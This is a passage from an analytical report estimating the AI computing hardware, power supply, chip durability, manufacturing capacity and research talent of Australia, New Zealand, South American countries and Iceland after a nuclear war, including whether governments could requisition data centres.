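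Argentina's best-known project is still a proposal. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine energy company, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia of up to 500 MW, costing up to US$25 billion. The letter does not oblige either company to build it. The country's main public supercomputer, Clementina XXI, has a few hundred Intel accelerators and is used by the weather service and researchers.

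Foreign cloud companies own most large-scale computing in Chile and Uruguay. Google has run a data centre near Santiago since 2015 and began building one outside Montevideo in 2024. It dropped its original design for a second Chilean site after a court objected to the permit over the site's planned water use. The Tony Blair Institute places both countries among those with reliable energy and a limited AI sector, and Brazil in the opposite group.

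In Iceland, the British company Nscale agreed to install 4,600 Nvidia chips at a campus belonging to Verne, another data-centre firm. If these chips are the same class as those in Melbourne, they would equal about 11,500 H100s.

### Compared with the rest of the world

Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, may be the largest AI data centre in the United States. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW and its chips at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 32 times the Melbourne figure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November, behind a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the ranking is uncertain, but an error of that size would hardly affect the comparison with Melbourne.

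Melbourne's chips come to about 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The American share is around three-quarters by most counts, but the Chinese share depends on the measure. In May 2025 China had 15% of the performance of the GPU clusters in Epoch AI's database. *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11% of AI compute measured by electricity but only about 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe has roughly 5%, mostly in the Nordic countries.

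No source gives the less-affected states' share of AI hardware. The World Bank found that middle-income countries other than China and India had 1% of the capacity in a set of 500 high-performance computing systems, though they have 48% of the world's people. That group includes Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Indonesia. A University of Oxford study that The Decoder summarises looked at where nine large cloud companies offer AI chips and found almost none in Africa or South America.

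Australia therefore probably has at most about 1% of the world's AI compute, and the other less-affected states together probably have less than Australia. This estimate is based on the Melbourne figure, a guess at what the cloud companies hold, and the small amount of compute in middle-income countries. It could be off by a factor of two or three without changing the ranking of countries.

### Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

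Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They have data centres in many countries, so a table of owners may include a chip in Sydney in the American total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where chips are or who uses them. Owners and users can differ, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute.

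Firmus is the simplest case for an Australian government because it is an Australian company that owns the chips and keeps them in Melbourne. Its investors, who include Nvidia, the trading firm Jane Street and funds run by Blackstone, would not be operating the machines. However, Firmus has announced a multi-year agreement with an unnamed "global hyperscale customer" for Project Southgate, the programme that includes the Melbourne site. So an overseas company may have first claim on those chips and may be running its own software on them.

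Control of the Western Downs campus would be more complicated. Anthropic appears to be a tenant there. Both techAU and Exame's *Por que esse estado na Austrália disse não para um data center* (2026) describe it as one, and Exame cites a stock exchange announcement by Dexus, an Australian property company with a stake in the project. The Queenslander instead calls the campus a joint venture between Zerra DC and Anthropic. If Anthropic is a tenant, Zerra DC, a Singaporean developer, would control the building and an American company would use it. None of these reports says who would own the chips. The lease is with an Australian subsidiary of Anthropic, which would help the government in an emergency because Australian ministers and courts could give the subsidiary orders even if its parent in San Francisco no longer answered.

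CDC is the clearest example of large-scale local ownership. The New Zealand investment company Infratil and two Australian government funds own nearly all of it. But most of the computers in its buildings belong to its customers, so controlling CDC would not in itself bring control of any AI chips.

### Could a government requisition them?

Most governments can take private property in an emergency. In Australia, the law that most obviously applies to data centres is the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. After a serious incident, the home affairs minister can authorise an order requiring an operator to take a specific action, such as restoring a service. Parliament wrote these powers for cyberattacks and extended most of them to other emergencies in 2024. If an operator cannot or will not deal with a cyberattack, the government's signals agency can step in as a last resort.

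Those powers exist to protect services that the operator already provides, so an order to keep hospital records online would fit them well. It would be much harder to justify using them to make a cloud company clear existing work off its chips and run a government model instead.

An older law, the Defence Act 1903, applies more directly. Section 67 requires the owners of vehicles, horses, mules, bullocks, boats or any goods to hand them over, for payment, when the armed forces need them. Servers are surely goods, but the forces would have to need them for a military purpose, and using them to plan the wheat harvest might not qualify.

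State laws could be more useful. In Victoria, where Firmus has its chips, the premier can declare a state of disaster, and a minister can then take possession of anyone's property and use it. Queensland's Public Safety Preservation Act 1986 lets the police officer in charge of a declared emergency demand equipment from its owner and direct a person who knows how to operate it to do so. The power to direct operators may matter more than the power to take equipment, because few people can run a large AI cluster.

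Australia's federal government would have to pay for anything it took, because the constitution allows the federal parliament to acquire property only on just terms. In 1944 the High Court applied this rule to vacant land in Sydney that the army had occupied. Arthur Dalziel, who ran a car park there, won his case although he only rented the land by the week. OpenAI or Anthropic, as tenants, could presumably make a similar claim. Having to pay might slow a government down in peacetime. After a nuclear war, the cabinet could ask Parliament for sweeping powers, as it did in 1939, and argue about compensation later.

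New Zealand's Civil Defence Emergency Management Act 2002, which the government has been working to replace, lets officials requisition equipment in a declared emergency if they urgently need it to save lives. They could more easily justify taking a generator or a digger than a data centre, for which they would have to show that people would die without the computing.

Brazil's constitution lets the authorities use private property when the public is in imminent danger, and requires compensation only if the property is damaged. In 2020, during the pandemic, the federal government requisitioned ventilators that the state of Maranhão had already ordered, but a Supreme Court judge made the manufacturer deliver them to the state. A president and a powerful governor could have a similar dispute over chips. In Chile, the president can requisition goods during a foreign war or a declared catastrophe.

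Argentina's constitution looks stricter. Article 17 forbids any armed body to make requisitions, and expropriation requires a law and payment in advance. But the national defence law still lets civilian authorities demand goods and services in wartime.

### What would a requisition deliver?

A government that took over a data centre would get the building, the chips and perhaps the staff, but it might not get a working system. Engineers often manage cloud servers over the network from offices in other countries, and few people need to be on site. In 2023 a power dip knocked out the cooling at a Microsoft campus in Sydney, where iTnews reported that the company had three staff. Microsoft's review found that this was too few to restart the cooling quickly enough, and the company raised the night team to seven.

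Some of the software that controls a cloud also runs abroad. In one documented example, Amazon's system for granting permissions, the part that changes permissions is in northern Virginia, while each region has its own copy of the part that checks them. If the connection to Virginia were lost, Australian customers could probably keep using the access they already had, but nobody could add a user or change a user's permissions. A cluster that Firmus runs for itself would depend less on software abroad, though its customer's software might still rely on it.

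Access to model weights is a separate problem, because developers usually encrypt the weights of their private models and keep the key in a system they control. Recent Nvidia chips can also keep a model encrypted in memory while they run it. A developer can therefore place a copy of its best model in a foreign data center without giving the weights to the center's owner or the local government. If the developer's key system were abroad and stopped responding, every copy of the model could become unusable.

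A requisition would therefore be most useful to a country that already had open-weight models on its own storage, because it could erase the foreign tenant's software and load a model that anyone may use. It would lose the tenant's better private model, which an agreement made beforehand could have allowed it to use.

A government could secure such an agreement by making it a condition of planning approval or of a large contract. The developer would have to keep a working copy and its key in the country, under rules on when the government may use them. Developers would have good reason to object, because each additional keyholder makes theft more likely. The reports on the Sydney and Queensland projects mention no such agreement. NEXTDC calls its campus a "sovereign AI facility", but it uses the term for security standards and assurances about where customers' data goes, which give Australia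 no claim on OpenAI's models.

### Is the compute base still small?

Australia has few AI chips in operation by current standards, although its data centre capacity as a whole is not small. It has roughly the AI hardware that a leading company had two or three years ago, which might be enough to run strong models and adapt them. In August 2024, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of was a Google site in Nebraska with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Melbourne now has more than half that many, but the largest known site has doubled in size every seven months since then.

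This description could be out of date by about 2028. One 360 MW building at Western Downs, with chips as efficient as those in Melbourne, would hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times the Melbourne total. The first phase of OpenAI's Sydney campus would add more. But *Compute Forecast* projects that global AI capacity will also grow, from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031. Even if all of Australia's forecast 3.9 GW went to AI in 2030, the country would have little more than 1% of the total. Australia's share would be large only if a war destroyed other countries' data centres.

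Brazil is the other country where the label might stop applying. It has land, an existing industry and more than 2 GW of announced AI sites, but these announcements are no better evidence of installed hardware than those in Queensland, and the general capacity around Campinas doesn't show that Brazil has AI chips. Judging by what is public today, Brazil has little AI hardware. New Zealand also has little, probably mostly what Microsoft, Amazon and CDC's customers have installed around Auckland.

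Argentina, Chile and Uruguay have very little publicly known AI hardware, and the Patagonian project would change that only for Argentina. South Africa's planned 3,000 chips are fewer than Iceland's. Indonesia's cloud regions may hold more, because Indonesia is a much larger market, but the cloud companies disclose no chip counts.

Iceland has little AI hardware in total but a lot for its population. If Nscale installs all 4,600 chips, the country will have nearly twenty times as many H100-equivalents per person as Australia has from the Melbourne site. All of these chips would be at Keflavík, the most likely target in Iceland.

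## How long could the hardware run without imports?

The chips in Melbourne and Keflavík would be useful after a war only while they had electricity, cooling and someone able to repair them. Most of the less-affected states have plenty of electricity for a site of that size. None can make replacement chips, so the main limit is how quickly the existing ones fail.

### Power stations and soot

The table gives approximate figures for 2024. Tasmania has its own row because it runs on hydropower, unlike the rest of Australia. The last two columns compare the IT power of a site like the one in Melbourne, and of a 1 GW site, with each grid's average output.

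| Grid | Average output | Main sources | Output lost if wind and solar fell by the world average | 41 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 32 GW | Coal 45%, solar 18%, gas 17%, wind 12%, hydro 5% | 18% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Tasmania | 1.2 GW | Hydro 80%, wind 17%, solar 3% | 9% | 3% | 83% |
| New Zealand | 5 GW | Hydro 54%, geothermal 20%, wind 9%, gas 9%, coal 5% | 4% | 0.8% | 20% |
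| Brazil | 86 GW | Hydro 56%, wind 14%, solar 10%, biomass 8%, gas 6% | 13% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Argentina | 16.5 GW | Mostly gas 56%, hydro 22%, wind 11%, nuclear 7%, solar 2% | 6% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Chile | 10 GW | Hydro 29%, solar 22%, coal 17%, gas 14%, wind 13% | 22% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Uruguay | 1.7 GW | Hydro 45%, wind 33%, biomass 17%, solar 3% | 16% | 2% | 59% |
| Iceland | 2.3 GW | Hydro 70%, geothermal 30% | None | 2% | 43% |

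In *The Impact of Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios on Renewable Energy Production*, Varne, Blouin and colleagues (2024) calculated the world averages for solar and wind output from the 150 Tg simulation by Coupe and colleagues. They assumed that a solar panel's output falls in proportion to the sunlight reaching the ground, and that a turbine's output varies with the cube of the wind speed. In the first full calendar year after the war, solar output falls by 74% and wind output by 41%. With that cubic relationship, a drop of about 16% in wind speed would cause that loss of wind power. Combined output takes 10 to 11 years to recover.

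The paper's main result, a 59% fall in energy supply, is for a hypothetical world powered entirely by wind and solar. Today's grids would lose much less, as the table shows, though Australia and Chile would lose around a fifth of their electricity.

Those two figures are rough. In the simulation, solar farms keep about 45% of their normal output in the tropics and 20% or less in the northern middle and high latitudes. Wind farms keep about 40% in the tropics and 65% in the north. Varne and colleagues give no separate average for the southern middle latitudes, where Melbourne, Santiago and Auckland are. The winter sun is low there too, so its light takes a longer path through the soot, but the soot is slightly thinner. They also used only one climate simulation, of the 150 Tg case. A war that produced 30 Tg would dim the panels less, but nobody seems to have calculated by how much.

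Hydropower is harder to judge. Varne and colleagues call it "arguably" more resilient than wind or solar but didn't model it. Dams depend on rain and snowmelt, and the simulated nuclear winter cuts global rainfall by more than half at its worst. River flow can fall by a larger share than rainfall because soil and plants absorb water before it reaches rivers, although weak sunlight would also reduce evaporation. Cold could reduce river flow further in New Zealand, southern Chile and Iceland by keeping more water on the mountains as snow. It would also reduce melt from the glaciers that feed many Icelandic rivers.

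Ordinary droughts already strain hydroelectric systems. New Zealand's lakes hold only about a tenth of a year's electricity, and in the dry winter of 2024 power became so expensive that some mills shut. Tasmania's lakes can hold more than a year's supply, but they fell to about an eighth of capacity in early 2016, after a dry spring and the failure of the state's power cable to the mainland. The state had to hire diesel generators. Brazil rationed electricity for about nine months in 2001 and 2002. A nuclear winter could bring several years like these in a row. Iceland and New Zealand would at least have geothermal power, which doesn't depend on the weather.

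### Fuel and parts for the grid

Soot would not affect coal and gas plants directly, but they need fuel. Australia has its own. In Victoria, electric excavators and conveyor belts carry brown coal to power stations beside the mines, so more than half of the state's electricity needs very little diesel. The same grid supplies the Melbourne chips. Argentina has large gas fields. Chile imports nearly all of its coal, and its gas comes from Argentina by pipeline or from overseas by ship, so it might lose the coal but keep some of the gas. New Zealand's gas output is falling, and it supplements its own coal with imports from Indonesia.

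All of these grids need imported parts. Solar farms, for example, use inverters that come mostly from China. Building more solar farms after the war would make little sense. A farm normally takes 1 to 4 years to generate as much energy as its construction consumed, and Varne and colleagues estimate that it would take 3 to 12 years under the soot.

Transformers are the most worrying item, because a grid cannot work without them and large ones take months to build. Brazil is in the best position because it has WEG, a big manufacturer of transformers and generators, and a steelworks that makes the special steel for their cores. Australia also builds large transformers but imports that steel. Jehn et al. note that more industrialised countries can convert some factories to make spare parts, which also favours Brazil.

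### Where electricity would limit AI

A site like Melbourne's would use less than 1% of the electricity on the larger grids and about 3% of Tasmania's. Unless their grids broke down, these countries would all have enough electricity to run the AI hardware they have now.

A 1 GW site would take a fifth of New Zealand's electricity, more than half of Uruguay's and most of Tasmania's, and cooling would add to those shares. The plans for Western Downs allow an extra 50% for cooling and other overheads at peak, which brings the full campus to about 30% of Queensland's average consumption. techAU reports that the early stages could draw on gas-fired stations a couple of kilometres away. If so, the campus's power supply would be fairly secure as long as the gas wells kept producing.

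Aluminium smelters could change this calculation. They use roughly two-thirds of Iceland's electricity, and the one at Tiwai Point can draw about 570 MW from New Zealand's grid. Both countries import the alumina that smelters turn into metal. If the shipments stopped, the smelters would shut down and free their electricity for other uses. At the Western Downs ratio, the power Tiwai Point uses could run about 380 MW of computers. However, New Zealand's alumina comes mainly from Queensland, so that smelter might keep running. Governments might also use any spare power for something other than AI.

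### A data centre after the last ship

Suppose that the Melbourne site survives undamaged and imports stop on a single day.

If the grid fails, batteries keep the computers on for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Data centres commonly store enough fuel for one to three days. Including cooling, this site would draw about 50 MW and burn roughly 300,000 litres of diesel a day. A month's supply would be 9 million litres, a tenth of New Zealand's strategic diesel reserve. A government short of fuel for tractors would not allow that, so the site would have to shut down during a long blackout and restart afterwards. Being switched off would not damage the chips.

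**The first weeks.** Australia has more than a dozen international submarine cables and New Zealand has four. Many run to California, Hawaii, Guam, Japan or Singapore, and a cable is useless if nobody operates the station at the far end. Breaks would also last much longer, because repairs need specialised ships. After a volcanic eruption cut Tonga's cables in 2022, it took about five weeks to restore the international link and 18 months to restore the domestic one, even with the rest of the world working normally. The cables between Australia and New Zealand could keep working until something broke them.

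A cluster does not need these cables to run a model stored on its own disks. But its operators would lose help from engineers abroad and could no longer download software, so they would have only the models, drivers and code already in Australia.

In the second and third months, software would start to fail because the digital certificates that computers use to identify one another expire, many after 90 days, and some commercial management programs stop when they can't confirm a licence. Most of the software that AI models need is open source, and Nvidia's basic drivers work without contacting the company. A capable team could issue its own certificates and replace the licensed programs, though this would be much easier before overseas internet connections were lost.

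For the rest of the first year, pumps, fans, filters and coolant would need regular maintenance. The Melbourne site has more rooftop cooling units than its announced chips require, so technicians could strip some for parts. The colder air of a nuclear winter would also reduce the cooling load. The Western Downs design needs only about 16,500 litres of water a day, some of it delivered by tanker, because its cooling liquid circulates in a closed loop.

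Network faults would be a steady nuisance. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba figures showing that 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, and that 0.051% of those switches crash or have a serious error. If each of Melbourne's 18,400 chips has one link, about ten links would fail every month. Most would need a new cable or optical plug. Operators could use spares at first, but would later have to take parts from machines that no longer worked.

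From the second year, power supplies, voltage regulators and backup batteries would wear out. Technicians could take many replacement components from other electronics, since capacitors and fans are common. A failure in the building's transformers or switchgear would be worse because it could stop thousands of chips at once. In October 2025, transformer failures halted about two-thirds of production at an Icelandic aluminium smelter, and its owner expected replacements to take nearly a year, even though factories and shipping were working normally.

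### How fast would the chips fail?

The simplest model assumes that the same share of the remaining chips fails every year:

N(t) = N0 × (1 − f)^t

If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year, half of the stock is gone after t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − f) years. This is about 13.5 years at a failure rate of 5% a year and about 7.3 years at 9%.

The 9% figure is based on a real training run. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100 chips, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 220 of these to faults in the chips or their memory. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, Meta would have lost 1.3% of its chips in 54 days, or about 9% a year.

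The same method gives a lower rate for a later and larger Meta job. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 chips. At eight chips per server, that is roughly one interruption per chip every ten years. The chips themselves, including their memory, caused about 32% of the interruptions, which gives a rate of 3.3% a year. Another 18% came from a category of connected devices that included some of the chips, and counting all of those would raise the rate to about 5%. Part of the improvement since Llama 3 came from removing malfunctioning chips early, which an isolated country with no spares could not do as freely.

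Many interruptions do not destroy the chip, so both calculations probably overstate the losses. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 training jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, with 256 chips, restarting fixed 73% of failures.

A small experiment with old hardware is more encouraging. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, bought second-hand Nvidia V100 chips, removed the weak ones with stress tests, and ran a cluster of 128 for a year in second-hand servers. They recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 with a reset. The other eight needed replacement parts: five ordinary processors (CPUs), two network cards and one AI chip. They report this as a device failure rate of 6.25% a year, but the rate for the AI chips alone was under 1%. That lower figure is based on a single failure, so the true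 rate could easily be several times higher.

The most worrying figures come from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. If there were no supplier after a war and nobody else could do the repairs, half of the hardware would be gone in about three years at the lower rate and just over one year at the higher.

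The table applies four of these rates to the Melbourne site's 46,000 H100-equivalents.

| Yearly or monthly loss | Basis | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% a year | Meta's later job (Salpekar and colleagues) | 38,900 | 32,900 | 20.7 years |
| 5% a year | The same job, counting all connected devices | 35,600 | 27,500 | 13.5 years |
| 9% a year | Llama 3 training | 28,700 | 17,900 | 7.3 years |
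| 2% a month | IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 13,700 | 4,100 | 2.9 years |

The model's weakest assumption is that the failure rate never changes. Solder joints crack and fans wear out, so an ageing cluster probably fails more often. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a chip lasts about five to seven years, but the second-hand cluster was still running on V100s more than seven years after that chip came out. Companies replace chips after about three years mainly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

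Newer chips may also be more fragile. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s suffer uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, perhaps because they have more memory. The evidence on memory is inconsistent, though. Memory caused more interruptions than anything else in Meta's later job, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found it over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip. That study covered a university system of 1,168 chips, and its results come mainly from A100s and the related A40s. The Melbourne chips are newer than any of these, and nobody has run them for long enough to know whether they are more fragile.

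Some failing chips keep running but give wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from this corruption or related numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. Repaired machines also need monitoring because, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again.

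### Stripping machines for parts

Technicians could slow the decline considerably by taking working parts from dead servers. The second-hand cluster had 16 servers, each with eight AI chips and two CPUs, and five of its 32 CPUs failed, a yearly rate of about 16%. If those five had been in different servers and nobody had moved any parts, five servers would have been out of action, along with their 40 AI chips, nearly all of which still worked. By pooling the 27 surviving CPUs, technicians could have kept 13 servers running instead of 11, with a total of 104 chips.

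CPUs, memory, disks and power supplies from Australia's many ordinary servers could keep some AI machines running, especially those with older and simpler designs. In the Melbourne systems, Nvidia's own CPU shares a board with the AI chips, so a replacement could come only from another machine of the same kind.

The work needs people who can diagnose and repair circuit boards. Cao and colleagues warn that organisations without a supplier's support must build up that skill themselves or discard more hardware. Operators could also save chips by running them more gently or keeping some switched off as a reserve. With skilled staff and plenty of donor machines, it seems reasonable to expect half of the chips to still work after about ten years. Without them, the number working would more likely fall to half after three years. Both figures are judgements based on the rates above, since no one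 has tried to run a large AI cluster without new parts.

Losing chips would affect inference less than training. Servers that run a finished model can work independently, so losing one removes only that server's share of the capacity. In normal training, thousands of chips work in step, and one failure stops them all. At Meta's later failure rate, a job using all 18,400 Melbourne chips would stop about five times a day. That is tolerable, since Meta's job on 32,000 chips still spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training.

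Retired chips could add to the stock. A set of 128 older V100 chips ran a model with 70 billion parameters, with each chip handling about one layer and passing its results to the next. Together they produced about 1,500 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while eight H100s produced nearly 20,000 and used roughly one-thirtieth as much electricity per token. The V100s are uneconomical today, but a country that had no new chips, and had electricity its smelters no longer used, might accept their inefficiency.

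### Making new chips

The less-affected states have very little chip manufacturing, and none of it is close to what AI needs. Brazil probably has the most. CEITEC, a state-owned company in Porto Alegre, has a plant designed to print circuits at 600 nanometres (nm). The government started to close it in 2020 but reversed the decision in 2023, intending to make power-control devices there. Other Brazilian firms package memory chips, but they import the silicon.

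Australia has a small specialist chip plant in Sydney, which Silanna has run, and a network of university clean rooms that make experimental devices, including parts for quantum computers. The clean rooms can make sophisticated single devices but not thousands of identical chips. New Zealand has research laboratories and an Auckland firm, Buckley Systems, that builds magnets for the machines that implant atoms in silicon. Argentina has research clean rooms, and Uruguay has some chip designers. Iceland, Brazil and Australia have all produced raw silicon, but chips need a far purer form.

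Making a chip means coating a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, projecting a pattern onto it, etching the pattern into the surface, and repeating this with many layers. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The most advanced plants use machines that create extreme ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nm, by firing a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. AI chips also need stacks of fast memory, which come almost entirely from two South Korean firms and one American one. Joining the memory to the processor requires a difficult packaging step. AI Impacts adds that engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on by apprenticeship, and that other organisations have found it hard to copy.

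A cut-off region would have to start making chips with technology that is decades old. Intel made Pentium processors at 600 nm in 1994, with about 3.2 million transistors on roughly 150 square millimetres. An H100 has 80 billion on about 815 square millimetres, around 4,500 times the density. A 600 nm chip the size of an H100 would have fewer than 20 million transistors and be useless for modern AI. CEITEC's plant could do more good by making simple controllers and power devices to keep inverters, pumps and existing servers running, though it would still need wafers and chemicals. Without CEITEC's equipment, a region might begin with features several micrometres wide, like those on chips from the 1970s.

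Any estimate of how long it would take to rebuild chip production is a guess, based partly on past projects. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and TSMC had money, experienced staff and every machine available to buy. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, began in 2000, and its 7 nm chips appeared in 2022, still made with imported ASML machines. The global industry took about 23 years to get from 600 nm to the 12 nm process used for the V100, which is about the oldest chip that can run a large model tolerably.

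These cases suggest that getting a 600 nm line working would take one to three years, if its supplies last or someone finds substitutes. Reaching about 90 nm might take 10 to 20 years, since the whole industry took about ten. A chip like the V100 would probably take more than 20 years and could take twice that, even if Brazil and Australia worked together. Engineers would save time by knowing which methods work, but they would have far fewer suppliers and would compete with farms and power stations for skilled workers. At the 5% failure rate, more than half of today's chips would fail before a V100-class chip could be made.

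Trade could shorten the wait for replacement chips. Singapore makes chips at 28 nm and older standards, and it imports more than 90% of its food. If Singapore survived the war, Australian grain would be worth a great deal there. But its chip plants use machines and chemicals from Japan, Europe and the United States, so they would face shortages too. Buying used AI chips from surviving data centres in Malaysia would be quicker and would not require restarting the chip industry.

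## Do these states have the people, and what AI could they build?

Australia and Brazil each have more than 10,000 people who do AI research or build AI systems. Very few of them have trained a model on thousands of chips at once, and a country would need people with that experience to build a leading model with the hardware in Melbourne.

### Counting researchers

The broadest recent count, reported by Stanford HAI, covers people outside China who have published AI papers, datasets or models. The 2025 totals were 220,520 for the United States, 14,540 for Australia and 11,100 for Brazil. Australia has 53 such people per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. About half of those in Australia hold doctorates (roughly 7,300 people), compared with 18% in Brazil (roughly 2,000). Stanford HAI gives no figure for New Zealand, Argentina or Chile. If New Zealand had Australia's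 rate, it would have about 2,800 such people.

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's regional economic commission (ECLAC) publish a yearly index of AI in Latin America. The *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) counts 23,191 AI researchers in 19 countries, but only 3,446 who publish AI work consistently. According to ECLAC, 68% of the researchers are in Brazil and Mexico, which leaves about 7,400 in the other 17 countries, including Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. If the consistent publishers are distributed the same way, those 17 countries have about 1,100 of them.

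Chile produces 41.9 AI publications per million people, the most in the region, and came first in the 2026 Latin American AI index, ahead of Brazil and Uruguay, according to La Tercera's *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (2026). Argentina came sixth. Uruguay's strength is its software developers. La diaria's *Uruguay integra el grupo de países pioneros en IA* (2026) singles out their open-source work.

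The index is less useful for judging Brazil. In the 2025 edition, Chile scored highest for human talent, with 67 out of 100. Uruguay scored 59, Argentina 41, and Brazil below 35, which put it in the lowest group. This is probably because many of the measures are relative to population. A training team needs a certain number of specialists whether the country has 3 million people or 200 million, so Brazil is better placed than its score suggests.

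New doctorates will not quickly change these numbers. Brazil awards roughly 20,000 doctorates a year and Australia about 10,000, but only a small share are in computing. All 20 countries in the 2026 Latin American index have postgraduate AI programmes, but ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026) quotes ECLAC's warning that specialised skills are still scarce in the labour market.

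Papers at the top conferences are a stricter test. Australia is the only Southern Hemisphere country among the ten with the most first authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, according to a chart from The Economist reproduced in the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026). Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, looked at the institutions behind every paper accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the leading work. Only seven Latin American countries take part in elite conferences, according to ECLAC.

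These countries have steadily lost specialists to emigration, though recent losses look small. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 show a net loss of 1.75 people for Australia and 3.58 for Brazil. These are rolling averages, apparently per month, so the yearly losses would be about 20 and 40 people. Using LinkedIn profiles, Soto and colleagues found that most Latin American countries lose more AI specialists than they gain. Losses peaked sharply in 2022 and were especially heavy in Argentina and Venezuela. There seems to be no count of southern specialists already living abroad, though that number matters more here than the yearly losses.

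### Who has run a large training job?

An AI researcher can write excellent papers for a whole career without using more than a few dozen chips, and so never learn to manage a large training run. In a large run, engineers have to split the model across thousands of chips, keep the chips synchronized, notice within hours when training starts to go wrong, and decide whether to continue or go back to a saved copy. Most people with this experience work for a few companies in the United States and China. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, industry produced 87 and universities on their own produced one, and no Southern Hemisphere country appears among the main producers.

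Latam-GPT is the best-documented attempt in the south. CENIA launched it in February 2026 as an open model trained mostly on Spanish and Portuguese text. According to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, the model has 70 billion parameters, uses the design of Meta's Llama 3.1, and involved nearly 200 specialists in eight countries.

Soto and colleagues put Latam-GPT's training text at 200 billion tokens, and CNN Chile's *Microsoft se suma a Latam GPT* puts it at more than 300 billion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. A 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens would learn poorly, so CENIA very probably started with Meta's published weights and continued training them. If so, Latam-GPT is a good example of what a country without its own frontier industry can do by adapting an existing model.

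A common rule of thumb gives the size of the job:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training Latam-GPT, with its 70 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. La Opinión's *Lanzan Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that Amazon, which supplied the chips, says it helped cut the training time from 25 days to nine. Finishing in nine days would take around 460 H100-class chips, which fits the project's account of coordinating "hundreds". At about US$3 per chip-hour, renting them would cost some US$300,000. Swissinfo's *Chile lança Latam-GPT, IA que busca romper preconceitos sobre a América Latina* puts the cost of creating the model at US$550,000, while Soto and colleagues give nearly US$3 million, presumably for the whole project.

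Much of the scarce experience came from outside Chile. Omar Florez, a Peruvian who had spent over a decade in Silicon Valley at firms including IBM Research, Intel Labs and Twitter, leads the pre-training team. The model was trained on Amazon's cloud, and CNN Chile reports that it now runs on Microsoft's. Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's executive director, told AP that the region now has the technical capacity to build AI models (*Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America*, 2026). His claim seems fair for adapting a model on a few hundred rented chips. Alejandro Barros, an academic at the University of Chile, told AFP that competing with the largest models was impossible because their developers spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on infrastructure.

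Brazil has done similar work. In 2023 Maritaca AI, a company with roots in the University of Campinas, trained Meta's first LLaMA models further on Portuguese text. The largest resulting model, Sabiá-65B, has 65 billion parameters. The University of São Paulo has a large AI centre, and staff at the national computing laboratory and Petrobras know how to run large computers. In August 2026 the government announced a supercomputer programme, mainly to develop large language models, with projects split between Chinese and American partners (La República's *Brasil crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026)). Brazil and Chile have also agreed to train the second version of Latam-GPT together.

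Australia has more researchers but smaller models. Its main research institutions are the national science agency CSIRO, the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide, and universities in Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Maincode, a Melbourne start-up, has published a one-billion-parameter coding model and built a general one called Matilda. Another company, Sovereign Australia AI, ordered 256 Nvidia chips in 2025 to train its own models. The people with the most relevant experience of large computers probably work at Firmus, which runs the Melbourne site, and at the two national supercomputing centres.

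The broadcaster Te Hiku Media built New Zealand's best-known local model, a speech recogniser for the Māori language. The University of Waikato wrote Weka, a package of older machine-learning methods used by students worldwide. Neither project required a large computing cluster. Argentina has capable research groups at the universities of Buenos Aires and Córdoba, and Uruguay has one at the University of the Republic, but neither country has a publicly known large general model of its own.

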